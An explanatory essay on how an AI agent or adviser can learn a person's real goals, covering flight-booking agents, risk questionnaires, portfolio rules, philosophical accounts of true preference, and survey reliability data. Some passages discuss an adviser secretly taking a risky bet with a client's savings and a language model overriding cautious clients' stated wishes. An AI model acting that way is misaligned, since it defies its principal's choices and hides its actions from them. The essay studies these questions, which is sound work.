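# Eliciting a person's true goals before an AI agent acts for them

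## From a stated wish to an action taken for someone

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, comparing, negotiating and paying. To do this well, it needs information about what the person wants, which it usually gets from an instruction or by asking. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the ticket with the lowest fare, which is non-refundable and has an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the traveller is worse off because they would gladly have paid more to avoid a night in an airport. They thought this too obvious to mention, or did not think of it until the itinerary arrived.

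Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use this example to introduce a new version of the principal-agent problem from economics. The traveller is the principal, the person for whom someone acts, and the program is the agent. Textbook versions start from a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns a commission on every trade. Here the program gains nothing from the layover, and the problem arises because the traveller cannot put everything they want into words.

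A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as "the cheapest flight", while a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight but paid extra for short connections on each of their last five trips, the two disagree, and it isn't obvious which one the agent should trust. A statement can in principle be as exact as the speaker cares to make it, but people often struggle to write down what they want. A handful of choices, as Ellis and Huang point out, rarely determines a preference. The traveller might have chosen short connections because they hate airports or because an employer was paying. They may even have had no view on layovers until someone asked, and formed one while answering, in which case the answer is a constructed preference and partly a product of the question. Preference elicitation is any procedure that tries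 to find out what a principal wants, whether by questions, conversation or observed choices.

An obvious remedy is to make the traveller confirm the purchase. On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live test in which an AI agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The traveller first approved the specific booking and price, and Mastercard's system blocks any payment that does not match the approval. This protects the traveller from an agent that buys something else, but it helps with the layover only if the traveller notices it in the itinerary. Booking.com has an agent, Lola, that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). United Airlines, however, has barred AI agents from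 booking for travellers, citing security and federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

### Investing as a precedent

AI agents that buy airline tickets are too new to have much of a record. Financial advice has a long one and follows the same basic procedure. An intermediary asks a client a few questions, reduces the answers to a score, and then acts with the client's money. Regulators in the major developed markets require some form of this questioning. Researchers can compare the answers the firm keeps on file with what the client held and what the client did when the market eventually fell.

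An investment questionnaire is an imperfect comparison for a personal agent, because the agent's task is harder in one way and easier in another. The questionnaire is mostly meant to place people on one scale, from cautious to bold, while a traveller cares about price, time, comfort and perhaps a particular airline. If a short set of questions does badly on one scale, it will probably not do better on several. But most travellers have sat through a layover and know how they feel about it. Far fewer investors have lost a third of their savings, so many of them are answering questions about a preference they have never had to test.

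### From question to portfolio

A risk questionnaire is a short set of questions whose score places an investor in a risk category. The *Investor profile questionnaire* from Schwab, an American brokerage, has seven questions. Two concern when the client will withdraw the money and how fast. The other five cover knowledge of investments, willingness to take risk, current and past investments, the client's response to a 25% fall in value, and a choice among five hypothetical plans. Manulife's *Investor Profile Questionnaire*, from Canada, covers many of the same topics but uses a 20% fall and three model portfolios.

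An invented version with four questions is enough to show the mechanism.

| Question | 0 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | Within 3 years | In 3 to 10 years | After more than 10 years |
| How much risk will you take for a higher return? | Less than average | Average | More than average |
| Your investments lose 20% in three months. What do you do? | Sell | Nothing | Buy more |
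| Which range of yearly results would you choose? | −5% to +11% | −16% to +28% | −26% to +43% |

Suppose Anna has $200,000 and will not need it for twelve years. She gets 10 points for that time horizon and gives the middle answer to every other question, for a total of 25. The firm classes 0 to 13 points as conservative, 14 to 26 as moderate and 27 to 40 as aggressive, so Anna is moderate. Each category has a ready-made portfolio. Schwab MoneyWise's *Finding the Right Asset Allocation* gives model allocations with 20% in stocks for conservative investors, 60% for moderate ones and 95% for aggressive ones. Anna therefore puts $120,000 into stocks.

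If she had said that she would buy more after a fall, her score would have been 30 and her category aggressive, with $190,000 in stocks. That one answer about a hypothetical event would have put another $70,000 in stocks. In Schwab's historical figures, the moderate mix had an average return of 9.5% and lost 20.9% in its worst year, while the aggressive mix had an average return of 10.3% and lost 36.0% in its worst year.

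A single total can also hide a short time horizon. Anna's neighbour Ben needs his money in two years and scores 0 on the first question. He says he takes more risk than average, would buy after a fall, and picks the middle range of results. His total is also 25, so he gets the same portfolio as Anna, though he has almost no time to recover from a loss. Schwab avoids this mistake by scoring time horizon and risk tolerance separately, then using a grid of the two scores to find the client's profile. Clients with the shortest horizons never reach the risk questions, and Schwab suggests a portfolio of 60% cash and 40% short-term bonds for them.

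CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, is stricter. Its guide *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020) advises against including time horizon or finances in a risk-tolerance score, because averaging facts with attitudes distorts the weight of both. The guide also warns against asking people what they would do in a crash, as the Schwab and Manulife questionnaires both do, because investors are poor judges of their own future behaviour.

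A robo-adviser automates the whole sequence. It is an online service that turns questionnaire answers into a portfolio and usually manages it. Schwab's questionnaire covers goals, risk tolerance and timeline, and the service offers six risk profiles and more than 80 portfolio variations. A human adviser might ask Ben a further question after seeing his answers, but software does so only if its designers anticipated someone like him.

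### Willingness, means and need

Ben's case mixes up risk tolerance and risk capacity, which advisers try to keep apart. Risk tolerance is how much investment risk a person is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss their finances can bear. Advisers also work out a risk need, which is how much risk the person would have to take to reach a particular goal. Tolerance is an attitude, so the adviser has to ask about it or infer it. Capacity and need are largely arithmetic, although the goal used in the calculation is one the client stated.

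A CFA Institute guide describes Clint and Pat Bronson, who have $1.2 million, save $22,000 a quarter, and want $4.1 million when they retire in eleven years. They say that missing this target is unacceptable. To reach it they must earn 8.23% a year before their adviser's 1% fee. Under the guide's scheme, that requires at least 70% in growth assets such as stocks, so their need to take risk is high. Their capacity for risk is also high, because they have more than ten years, other income, and no plans to draw on the money. Their attitude to risk is more cautious, with a score of 19 on a scale from 6 to 30, where 14 to 22 is moderate.

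The Bronsons' stated goal conflicts with the risk tolerance they reported to their adviser. If a moderate portfolio earned them 5% a year after fees, they would finish with about $3.35 million, some $750,000 short of a target they call essential. If they take the bolder portfolio, they may panic and sell in a crash. The guide recommends caution, a second look at the goal, and continuing education to raise their tolerance. But an adviser who teaches clients to tolerate more risk is changing their preference rather than measuring it, perhaps for good reasons.

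A shorter horizon makes the conflict worse. If the Bronsons wanted to retire in five years with the same savings and target, they would need about 21% a year after fees, which no portfolio can guarantee. Their capacity would drop to low, because the guide rates it low for any horizon of five years or less, while their tolerance would stay the same. Need, capacity and tolerance would then call for three different portfolios, and averaging them into a single score would produce a portfolio that suits none of them.

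CFA Institute resolves such conflicts by ranking the three factors. Clients should not take more risk than their capacity allows, so if a goal needs more, they have to work longer, save more, spend less or aim lower. An adviser can never ignore low tolerance, but may "nudge" a client to take more risk when need and capacity both allow it. Need counts least, and there is a case for giving it even less weight. A household that must have $4.1 million can afford to lose less along the way than one that would merely like it, so an essential goal may be a reason to take less risk. Many investors seem to lean that way. The guide cites a 2014 survey by David Blake and Alistair Haig in which 52% would rather miss their goal than take more risk to reach it.

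### What an error in measuring attitude costs

The cut-offs and model portfolios in a questionnaire are largely conventions. Economic theory has an explicit rule for getting from attitude to portfolio, which Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson worked out in 1969:

equity share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more an investor expects to earn from stocks than from a safe asset. Variance is the square of volatility, which is the standard deviation of yearly stock returns. Risk aversion is a number that is higher for more cautious investors.

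The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* briefly derive the rule. CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, the assumption that people respond to a given percentage loss in the same way whether they are rich or poor. Putting a larger share into stocks raises the portfolio's expected return in proportion to the share, but raises its variance in proportion to the share squared. The investor minds that variance in proportion to their risk aversion. The first dollar in stocks therefore does more good through added return than harm through added risk, and each further dollar has a slightly smaller net benefit. At the best share, the benefit and harm from one more dollar are equal, and solving for that share gives the rule.

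Volatility of 18% gives a variance of 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. With an excess return of 5%, an investor with risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or about 77%, in stocks. An investor with risk aversion of 4 should hold about 39%. For Anna's $200,000, the difference is about $77,000.

Whether the gap between 2 and 4 is large depends on how precisely anyone can measure risk aversion. One common test uses a hypothetical coin toss that would either double a person's income for life or cut it by some fraction, and finds the largest cut the person would accept. Someone with risk aversion of 2 would accept a cut of up to about 33%, and someone at 4 would accept up to about 19%. That difference in answers halves the stock holding, from 77% to 39%. An investor whose answers suggest a risk aversion of 3, give or take one point, could belong anywhere in that range.

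Choosing among the ready-made portfolios is just as sensitive to errors in estimated risk aversion. Under the same market assumptions, a 60% equity share fits a risk aversion of about 2.6 and a 95% share fits about 1.6, so a difference of about one point in risk aversion separates the moderate investor from the aggressive one.

Like attitude to risk, the excess return is uncertain. The *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* notes mention estimates from 3% to 8%. At 18% volatility and risk aversion of 2, that range takes the equity share from 46% to well over 100%, which means borrowing to buy stocks. The rule also assumes that people have no income besides their investments, but most do, and they should usually hold more stocks than the rule implies. An adviser can correct these errors for all clients at once by improving the model, but correcting an error about Anna's attitude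 to risk requires better information about her.

How useful Anna's answers are depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than response error. Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what the questioner wants to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. Even if Anna scores 25 every year, her score may mostly reflect how much she knows about stocks rather than how much loss she could tolerate.

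## What could make a goal the person's true one

To judge whether a questionnaire is valid, an adviser needs some idea of what a correct answer would be. For body weight this is easy, since people have a weight whether or not anyone measures it. It is less clear what a stated goal should match. There are four main candidates for a person's "true" goal:

- what the person says they want (their stated preference)
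- what the person chooses (their revealed preference)
- what the person would want if informed and calm
- what the person endorses after living with the result

"Informed and calm" needs a standard. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ask what people would decide with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Nobody meets these conditions, so an adviser who applies the test always has to guess what the person would decide. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines and rejects this test. Here, a person endorses an agent's decision if they know how things turned out and would still want the agent to have made it.

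### Two investors

Carla is 25 and pays $5,000 a year into a pension. She wants no investment risk, so the money goes into a savings account. If it earns 1% a year above inflation, she will have about $244,000 in today's money after 40 years. If she instead chose a mix with plenty of stocks, it might earn 4% a year above inflation, though this isn't guaranteed, and she would then have about $475,000.

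David is 50 and has $300,000 in a stock fund. He said in a survey that he would sit through a 40% fall for higher returns. The market then falls 35%, and he sells everything for $195,000.

| Candidate | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| What they say | No stocks | Hold stocks through a fall |
| What they choose | No stocks | Sell |
| What they would want if informed and calm | Probably some stocks | Probably hold, or own fewer stocks from the start |
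| What they endorse later | Depends on 40 years of returns | Depends on whether the market recovers |

Carla's words and her choice agree, but they don't settle what her true goal is. "No risk" has two readings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) points out that a client can dislike both short-term losses and the chance of a poor retirement. An adviser who wants to defer to the client must then decide which dislike to follow. A savings account protects Carla from bad years in the market but makes a small pension more likely. Her choice of the account is weak evidence too. She may have picked it because it came first on the form, and if her employer had put her in a stock fund by default, she might never have left it.

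David's case is harder. He was calm when he answered the survey, but he didn't know what it is like to lose $105,000. By the time he sold, he knew and was no longer calm. He fails the informed-and-calm test both times, and if the missing information is how fear feels, it may be impossible to have that information and be calm at the same time.

A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen shows the same difficulty with lower stakes. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, whatever the time of delivery. Being hungry now is a poor reason to choose a particular snack for next week, but as Infante and colleagues note, that does not establish whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

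Later endorsement has a different weakness because it depends on luck. If the market regains its old level within three years, David will regret a sale that cost him $105,000. If it falls by another third, he will be glad that he saved $65,000. He made the same decision on the same information in both cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a partial fix. After a bad result, an AI agent could tell its user that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether they still want decisions like that one. The user then judges the gamble rather than the outcome. This would work for an agent that books flights every month, but an agent couldn't ask Carla until she was 65.

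### Whether there is a settled preference to find

So far the difficulty has been choosing among Carla's and David's preferences, but they may have had none until someone asked. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, notes that decision scientists often think of preferences as constructed on the spot, a view she traces to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. This is a stronger claim than that people's answers are noisy. If David had a fixed tolerance for loss and reported it with random error, an adviser could ask him ten times and take the average. But if he makes up a tolerance each time, there is no fixed tolerance for the average to estimate.

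In a well-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. People may have no real price for the mug. How a question is worded and asked can similarly affect answers about investment risk.

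Thoma's explanation is that people's attitudes are often fuzzy. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about size, commute and closeness to nature. One flat is small with a short commute, and another is large with a long one. The person prefers the first after a bad journey home, and the second after the estate agent shows them photographs of woodland. Thoma argues that neither choice has to be a mistake, because the person's desires don't determine how many square metres are worth ten minutes on a train.

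Comparing options two at a time can make this worse. Take three of Thoma's flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on more features will choose D over C, E over D, and C over E. An agent that learned this person's taste from such comparisons could not rank the three flats, because each loses to one of the others. This matters for personal agents, since most purchases involve several features.

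Attitudes to risk can be fuzzy too. The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle in 1953 that asks people to choose twice. These are the amounts that the statistician Leonard Savage used:

| | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

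Many people are cautious in choice 1 and bold in choice 2. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules this out. It scores each gamble by multiplying the value of every prize by its probability and adding up the results. Let *u* be the value a person puts on a prize, with nothing worth zero. Caution in choice 1 then means:

u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

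Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides gives:

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

Boldness in choice 2 means the reverse. To be consistent, a person must be cautious in both choices or bold in both, and the theory doesn't determine which. Savage was at first cautious in choice 1 and bold in choice 2, which is inconsistent. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and decided that he should have been cautious in choice 2. Infante and colleagues don't object to his reasoning, but see no reason to think that it led to the uniquely correct answer. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which resolution is truer to the person. An adviser who had to set a portfolio from Savage's two original answers could justify either a cautious one or a bold one.

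A person whose answers are unstable can still have a stable general disposition. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans by the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, who asked people how willing they were to take risks in general, and then in driving, money, sport and leisure, careers and health. Answers for different areas correlated at around 0.5, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. So a person may take more risks when driving than with money and still be cautious overall.

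Some of that shared factor may only reflect how people use rating scales, since a person who avoids high numbers will avoid them in every area. Even if all of it reflects a real general disposition, we might learn from it that Carla is more cautious than most people her age, but not whether she should have 20% or 50% in stocks. Many people probably have a settled attitude about how cautious to be in general but none about the specific percentages a portfolio requires.

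### The argument for correcting an answer

If answers are this fragile, perhaps an adviser should sometimes correct them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People sometimes state preferences that are mistaken.
2. Someone else can identify the mistake.
3. Correcting it serves the person's own aims.
4. Whoever makes the correction is competent and honest enough to trust with it.

The argument works best when the mistake is about a fact. Some energy companies sell an identical product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest one. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the customers surely want to pay less for the same thing. Carla would also be making a mistake if she thought that inflation could not reduce the value of money in a savings account.

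Premise 1 is weaker when the only sign of a mistake is inconsistency. David's survey answer conflicts with his sale, but the conflict doesn't show which of them was wrong. Inconsistency need not involve bad reasoning either. The experimenter tells people the probabilities, and they can repeat a figure such as 1%, yet some economists treat answers like Savage's as if people had misjudged the probabilities.

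Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker give the most explicit method for premise 2. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits those answers with a model that has one term for distorted probabilities and another for the extra weight people put on losses. The doctor then resets both terms to the values that expected utility theory implies and uses the corrected model to choose for the patient.

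Infante and colleagues object that such methods assume an "inner rational agent" whose complete and consistent preferences are distorted by human psychology. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but there may be no formula for weighing one against the other. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whatever is in front, as Joe does. So the question of what Joe would want if he were informed and calm may have no answer.

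Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that correction doesn't need an inner agent and can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Thoma also thinks the inner agent is dispensable, because on her account the corrected preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given their underlying desires, even if they don't already have them. She still rejects the method for people with fuzzy attitudes. Rationality may require them to settle on consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that there is one particular set they should settle on. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because it holds even if the psychology behind the method is right.

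Infante and colleagues propose a more modest alternative, which they call regularising. A doctor or adviser needs a consistent set of preferences to act on, so they tidy up the client's answers without claiming to have found the client's true preferences. A statistician does something similar when someone has two homes and the form has room for one address. A risk score is easier to defend as a way of tidying up answers than as a discovery about the client.

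Premise 3 leaves open whose values fill the gap. Thoma observes that supporters of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier food, and that the doctor's method imposes risk neutrality, or caring only about the average result. An adviser, or a language model that overrides cautious clients, could likewise assume that Carla wants as much money as possible at 65.

Whether more stocks would serve her aims depends on why she avoids risk. Her caution may be a means to something else, such as a secure old age, in which case replacing it with a better means would be an improvement. Or it may matter to her in itself, because she hates having her money at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cautious client whose adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up slightly richer than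 with a safe investment. The client has lost something they value only if caution was an end in itself. Most clients would probably sack the adviser, but that doesn't show which view is right, since someone who cares only about money also has good reason to sack a person who nearly lost it all.

Premise 4 is partly about incentives, since a manager who charges a percentage of invested assets earns more if Carla moves her money out of her savings account. It is also about what Carla can check. She can see whether an agent did what she said, but not whether it did what she would have wanted if she had unlimited cognitive abilities. That may be one reason why, as Infante and colleagues suggest, people who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices.

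The four premises are most consistent with each other when the adviser only corrects a false belief and then asks again. Carla hears what inflation does to savings, sees the two pension figures and the losses she might face on the way, and answers a second time. If she still refuses stocks, the case for overruling her is weak.

### Steering or persuading

Greg Davies, a specialist in behavioural finance, argues in an essay for CFA Institute that suitability, the legal requirement that advice fit the client, exists to "steer investors to better outcomes" rather than to reproduce their errors. He separates risk tolerance, which he regards as a stable, reasoned willingness to take risk over the long term, from passing attitudes such as panic or a special dislike of losses. In his view, only risk tolerance should determine how much risk a portfolio carries, within the limits of the client's risk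 capacity.

Davies says that when investors like David sell at the bottom of a crash, it is usually because they have run out of what he calls "emotional liquidity", not because they need the cash. A portfolio designed around that panic would hold too little in stocks for the rest of David's life, so Davies would keep the long-term level of risk and make David more comfortable with it at the lowest possible cost. The adviser might report results over longer periods, invest new money in instalments, or include a few familiar holdings. These measures can slightly reduce expected return, but they are worth it if they keep him from selling.

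Davies says that nobody can derive "ought" from "is", so the fact that investors hate losses doesn't mean that their portfolios should reflect it. The same principle applies to the stable attitude he prefers. Its stability is also just a fact about the person, so he needs a further reason to count stable attitudes more than fleeting ones. For a 40-year pension there is a fairly good reason, since the client will have the stable attitude for most of that time. The argument also depends on the trait being as stable and easy to measure as he believes.

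The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch put more weight on autonomy, which they define as a person's control over their own evaluations and choices. In their view, rational persuasion respects that control, while exploiting someone's psychological quirks reduces it, even when done for the person's own good. An adviser could therefore show Carla the figures, but could not exploit her tendency to pick the top item on a menu by listing the savings account last.

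This works better for Carla than for David. If his panic is as much a part of him as his survey answer, then respecting his control means selling when he says so. If the panic took control away from him, respecting it might mean refusing. Infante and colleagues argue that Hausman and Welch are themselves assuming an inner rational agent whose will psychology can bypass. One practical option is to ask David in advance whether he wants a waiting period before any large sale. He would then be restraining himself, but as with the survey, he would be deciding while calm and without ever having lived through a crash.

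### Whether an AI agent should copy its user

An AI agent that makes risky decisions needs some attitude to risk, and somebody has to choose it. In three OpenAI-funded reports for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two models for making that choice. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude, and users pick from a menu, much as employees pick a pension fund.

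Copying the user makes most sense when the agent speaks for them, for example by writing emails in their name, and less sense when they only want a good result. Copying can also go wrong because an agent may face many more decisions than a person does. Many people would turn down a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, yet would accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 a toss, and after 100 tosses the chance of being behind is only about 7%. An agent that refused each of 100 tosses because its user would refuse a single one would be too cautious by the user's own standards.

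If the agent doesn't copy, it needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. She argues that a driver with broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to delay the trip for repairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that she counts the harm of a loss but neglects the harm of a missed gain. In Carla's case, the missed gain could be about $230,000. Treating losses as more important is already risk-averse, so the rule assumes much of what it is supposed to justify.

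They end up favouring the tool model, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure individual attitudes precisely enough to copy them. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then matching them with one of five ready-made profiles. An AI travel agent on the most cautious setting would get its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and on the boldest setting one hour before. The agent could then adjust to feedback about travel without applying it to investments.

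However, a menu can also override people's wishes by leaving out the option they want. The reports use an older set of Schwab portfolios, with 30%, 60% and 80% in stocks, as a model and describe its lack of extremes as a strength. Carla wants no stocks, so none of these portfolios would give her what she asks for.

The choice of model also affects who is responsible when things go badly. Some philosophers fear that nobody will be, because neither the developer nor the user controlled the decision and it makes little sense to blame a program. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow Sven Nyholm, who treats the human and the machine as partners and holds the supervising partner responsible. If an adult and a child rob a bank together, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. On this view, the user bears more responsibility if the agent copies their attitude to risk, and the developer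 bears more if the agent uses a fixed default.

That only works if the supervisor can really supervise. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not escape blame by asking users to approve a plan at the last second, without the time or information to judge it. By the same reasoning, ticking a box marked "no risk" makes Carla responsible for a small pension only if the agent first explained what that choice was likely to cost her.

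## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Suppose Carla ticks "no risk" when her pension provider asks about risk, then ticks "average risk" when it asks again two years later. She may have changed her mind, or one answer may have been a mistake. Nobody could tell which from her answers alone. But a researcher who asks a few thousand people the same question twice can estimate how much of the variation in their answers comes from mistakes, and so how much to rely on a single answer.

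### An answer as attitude plus error

Classical test theory, which psychologists use to judge exams and personality tests, treats every answer as a sum:

answer = attitude + error

The attitude is the part that would come back every time somebody asked. The error is whatever else got into the answer on the day, such as a bad mood, a misread word or that morning's news. Nobody can see the two parts separately. But if errors are unrelated to attitudes, their variances add up to the variance of the answers, and reliability is the attitudes' share of the total:

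reliability = variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors)

Asking the same question twice gives an estimate of this share. The same attitude affects both answers, but each answer has its own independent error, so only the attitudes make the two answers correlate. If attitudes don't change between the two dates, the retest correlation equals the reliability, which is 1 when answers contain no error and 0 when they are nothing but error. A correlation of 0.47 would then mean that 47% of the variation in answers reflects real differences in attitude. The first answer would predict only about 22% of the variation in the second (0.47 squared), because both answers contain error.

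Reliability also determines the margin of error around one person's score. Anna scored 25 out of 40 on the invented questionnaire. If clients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 and a reliability of 0.47, the standard deviation of the errors is 8 × √(1 − 0.47), or 5.8 points, and 95% of errors are smaller than about 11 points. Anna's true score could plausibly be from 14 to 36, which covers the whole moderate category and most of the aggressive category. With a reliability of 0.80, the range would shrink to 18 to 32 and still include both categories.

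A retest correlation measures whether people keep their rank within a group. If every client became exactly one level more cautious, the correlation would be a perfect 1 although every answer had changed. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, compare this with intelligence, where people keep their rank for decades even though a night without sleep lowers anyone's score. Misreading a question the same way twice also raises the correlation, although both answers are wrong. Among clients with similar attitudes, the correlation will be low even if they answer carefully, because there is little real difference between them to detect.

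### What people answered the second time

The US Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times it asked which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take, from substantial risk to none. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. The correlation between their two answers was 0.47 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.50). Of these people, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more.

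The fact that 59% repeated their answer is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem. There were only four options and the answers clustered towards one end of the scale, so two different people would often have given the same answer too.

The Basel-Berlin Risk Study retested people after a shorter, calmer interval. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a daylong battery of 39 measures and retested 109 of them six months later. One item asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. According to Bakshi and colleagues' analysis, the Berlin group's first and second ratings correlated at 0.54. About one person in three changed their rating by at least two points, and one in six by at least three. Adding a retest group from Basel, for 171 people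 in all, raised the correlation to 0.57. Ratings changed almost as much over six uneventful months as over two years that included a financial crisis, which suggests that much of the instability is there from the start.

Other self-report measures in the study were more consistent. Across all of them, many with several questions, the average retest correlation was 0.68. For behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries for real money, it was 0.46. Frey and colleagues also computed a general score from what the measures had in common, and its retest correlation over six months was 0.85. People seem to have a lasting disposition towards risk, but a single question about money measures it poorly.

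Mata and colleagues pooled earlier retests over longer periods and found correlations of about 0.5 for self-reports after five years and about 0.2 for choices between lotteries. For comparison, the main personality traits, such as extraversion, correlate at about 0.6 over ten years, and life satisfaction and self-esteem at 0.35 to 0.4.

### A question with exact odds

People may read a vague phrase like "average" risk differently each time, but their answers also change when the question is precise. The coin toss over lifetime income, described earlier as a test of risk aversion, has exact odds and stakes. The US Health and Retirement Study put it to people in their fifties and early sixties as a choice between a safe job and a risky one. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) looked at the 693 who answered in both 1992 and 1994. The correlation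 between their two answers was only 0.27, and almost half switched category.

Some people later answered a reworded version in which both jobs were new, so that a dislike of leaving one's present job couldn't affect the choice. This let Kimball and colleagues separate two kinds of error. A fresh error occurs once. A persistent error comes back whenever the person meets the same wording, but doesn't carry over to the other version. They estimated the size of each part on a logarithmic scale of risk tolerance, which here means the reciprocal of risk aversion:

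| Part of the answer | Standard deviation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.73 | 0.53 | 18% |
| Persistent error | 0.73 | 0.53 | 18% |
| Fresh error | 1.39 | 1.93 | 64% |

Attitude and persistent error both carry over to a retest, so the retest correlation on this scale would be about 0.36, twice the share of variance that comes from attitude. Precise odds didn't make the answers more reliable, and may have made them less reliable because the question now requires some arithmetic.

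Allowing for error in people's answers greatly changes the recommended portfolio. If answers are taken at face value, the Merton-Samuelson rule, with the earlier assumptions of a 5% excess return and 18% volatility, implies that someone who would risk a 75% cut in income should hold more than five times their wealth in stocks, while someone who refuses to risk even a 10% cut should hold at most 20%. Kimball and colleagues estimated the average risk tolerance of people who give each answer, allowing for error. When people have answered the reworded question once, these estimates imply about 60% in stocks for the boldest group and 24% for the most cautious. When people have answered several times, the range widens to about 13% to 113% in their sample, because repeating an extreme answer is evidence that it reflects the person's true tolerance.

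### Error or a change of mind

Kimball and colleagues assume that attitudes never change, so they count every difference between a person's two answers as error. This assumption is too strict, since attitudes can change as people age, lose jobs or live through crashes.

Americans' average risk tolerance changed little around the 2008 crisis. The average answer in the Survey of Consumer Finances moved only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale. *Individual financial risk tolerance and the global financial crisis* also reports only a small change in investors' tolerance, and *Retirement investor risk tolerance in tranquil and crisis periods* (2011) reports a small rise in average risk aversion between early 2007 and late 2008. Yao and Curl (2011), in *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?*, did find that tolerance rose and fell with stock returns between 1992 and 2006. But a common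 shift as small as the one around 2008 can't explain why two people in five changed their answer.

A steady average could still hide real changes in opposite directions, since one household may have lost a job while another paid off its mortgage. Comparing different gaps between tests helps distinguish real change from random error in each answer. Error lowers the correlation by the same amount after six weeks as after six years, whereas real changes accumulate. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, with data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated that reliability, before any real change, was 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Correlations fell substantially as the gap grew. Mata and colleagues had seen little decline between five and ten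 years, but most of their long-run data came from one German survey.

Bakshi and colleagues make a similar calculation for the 2007–2009 answers. The variance of the change in people's answers is proportional to 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. If the question's true short-term reliability is 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, error contributes 1 − 0.57, or 0.43, which is about 80% of the variance. If it is 0.68, the average for self-report measures in the Basel-Berlin study, error contributes 60%. On these assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance was real.

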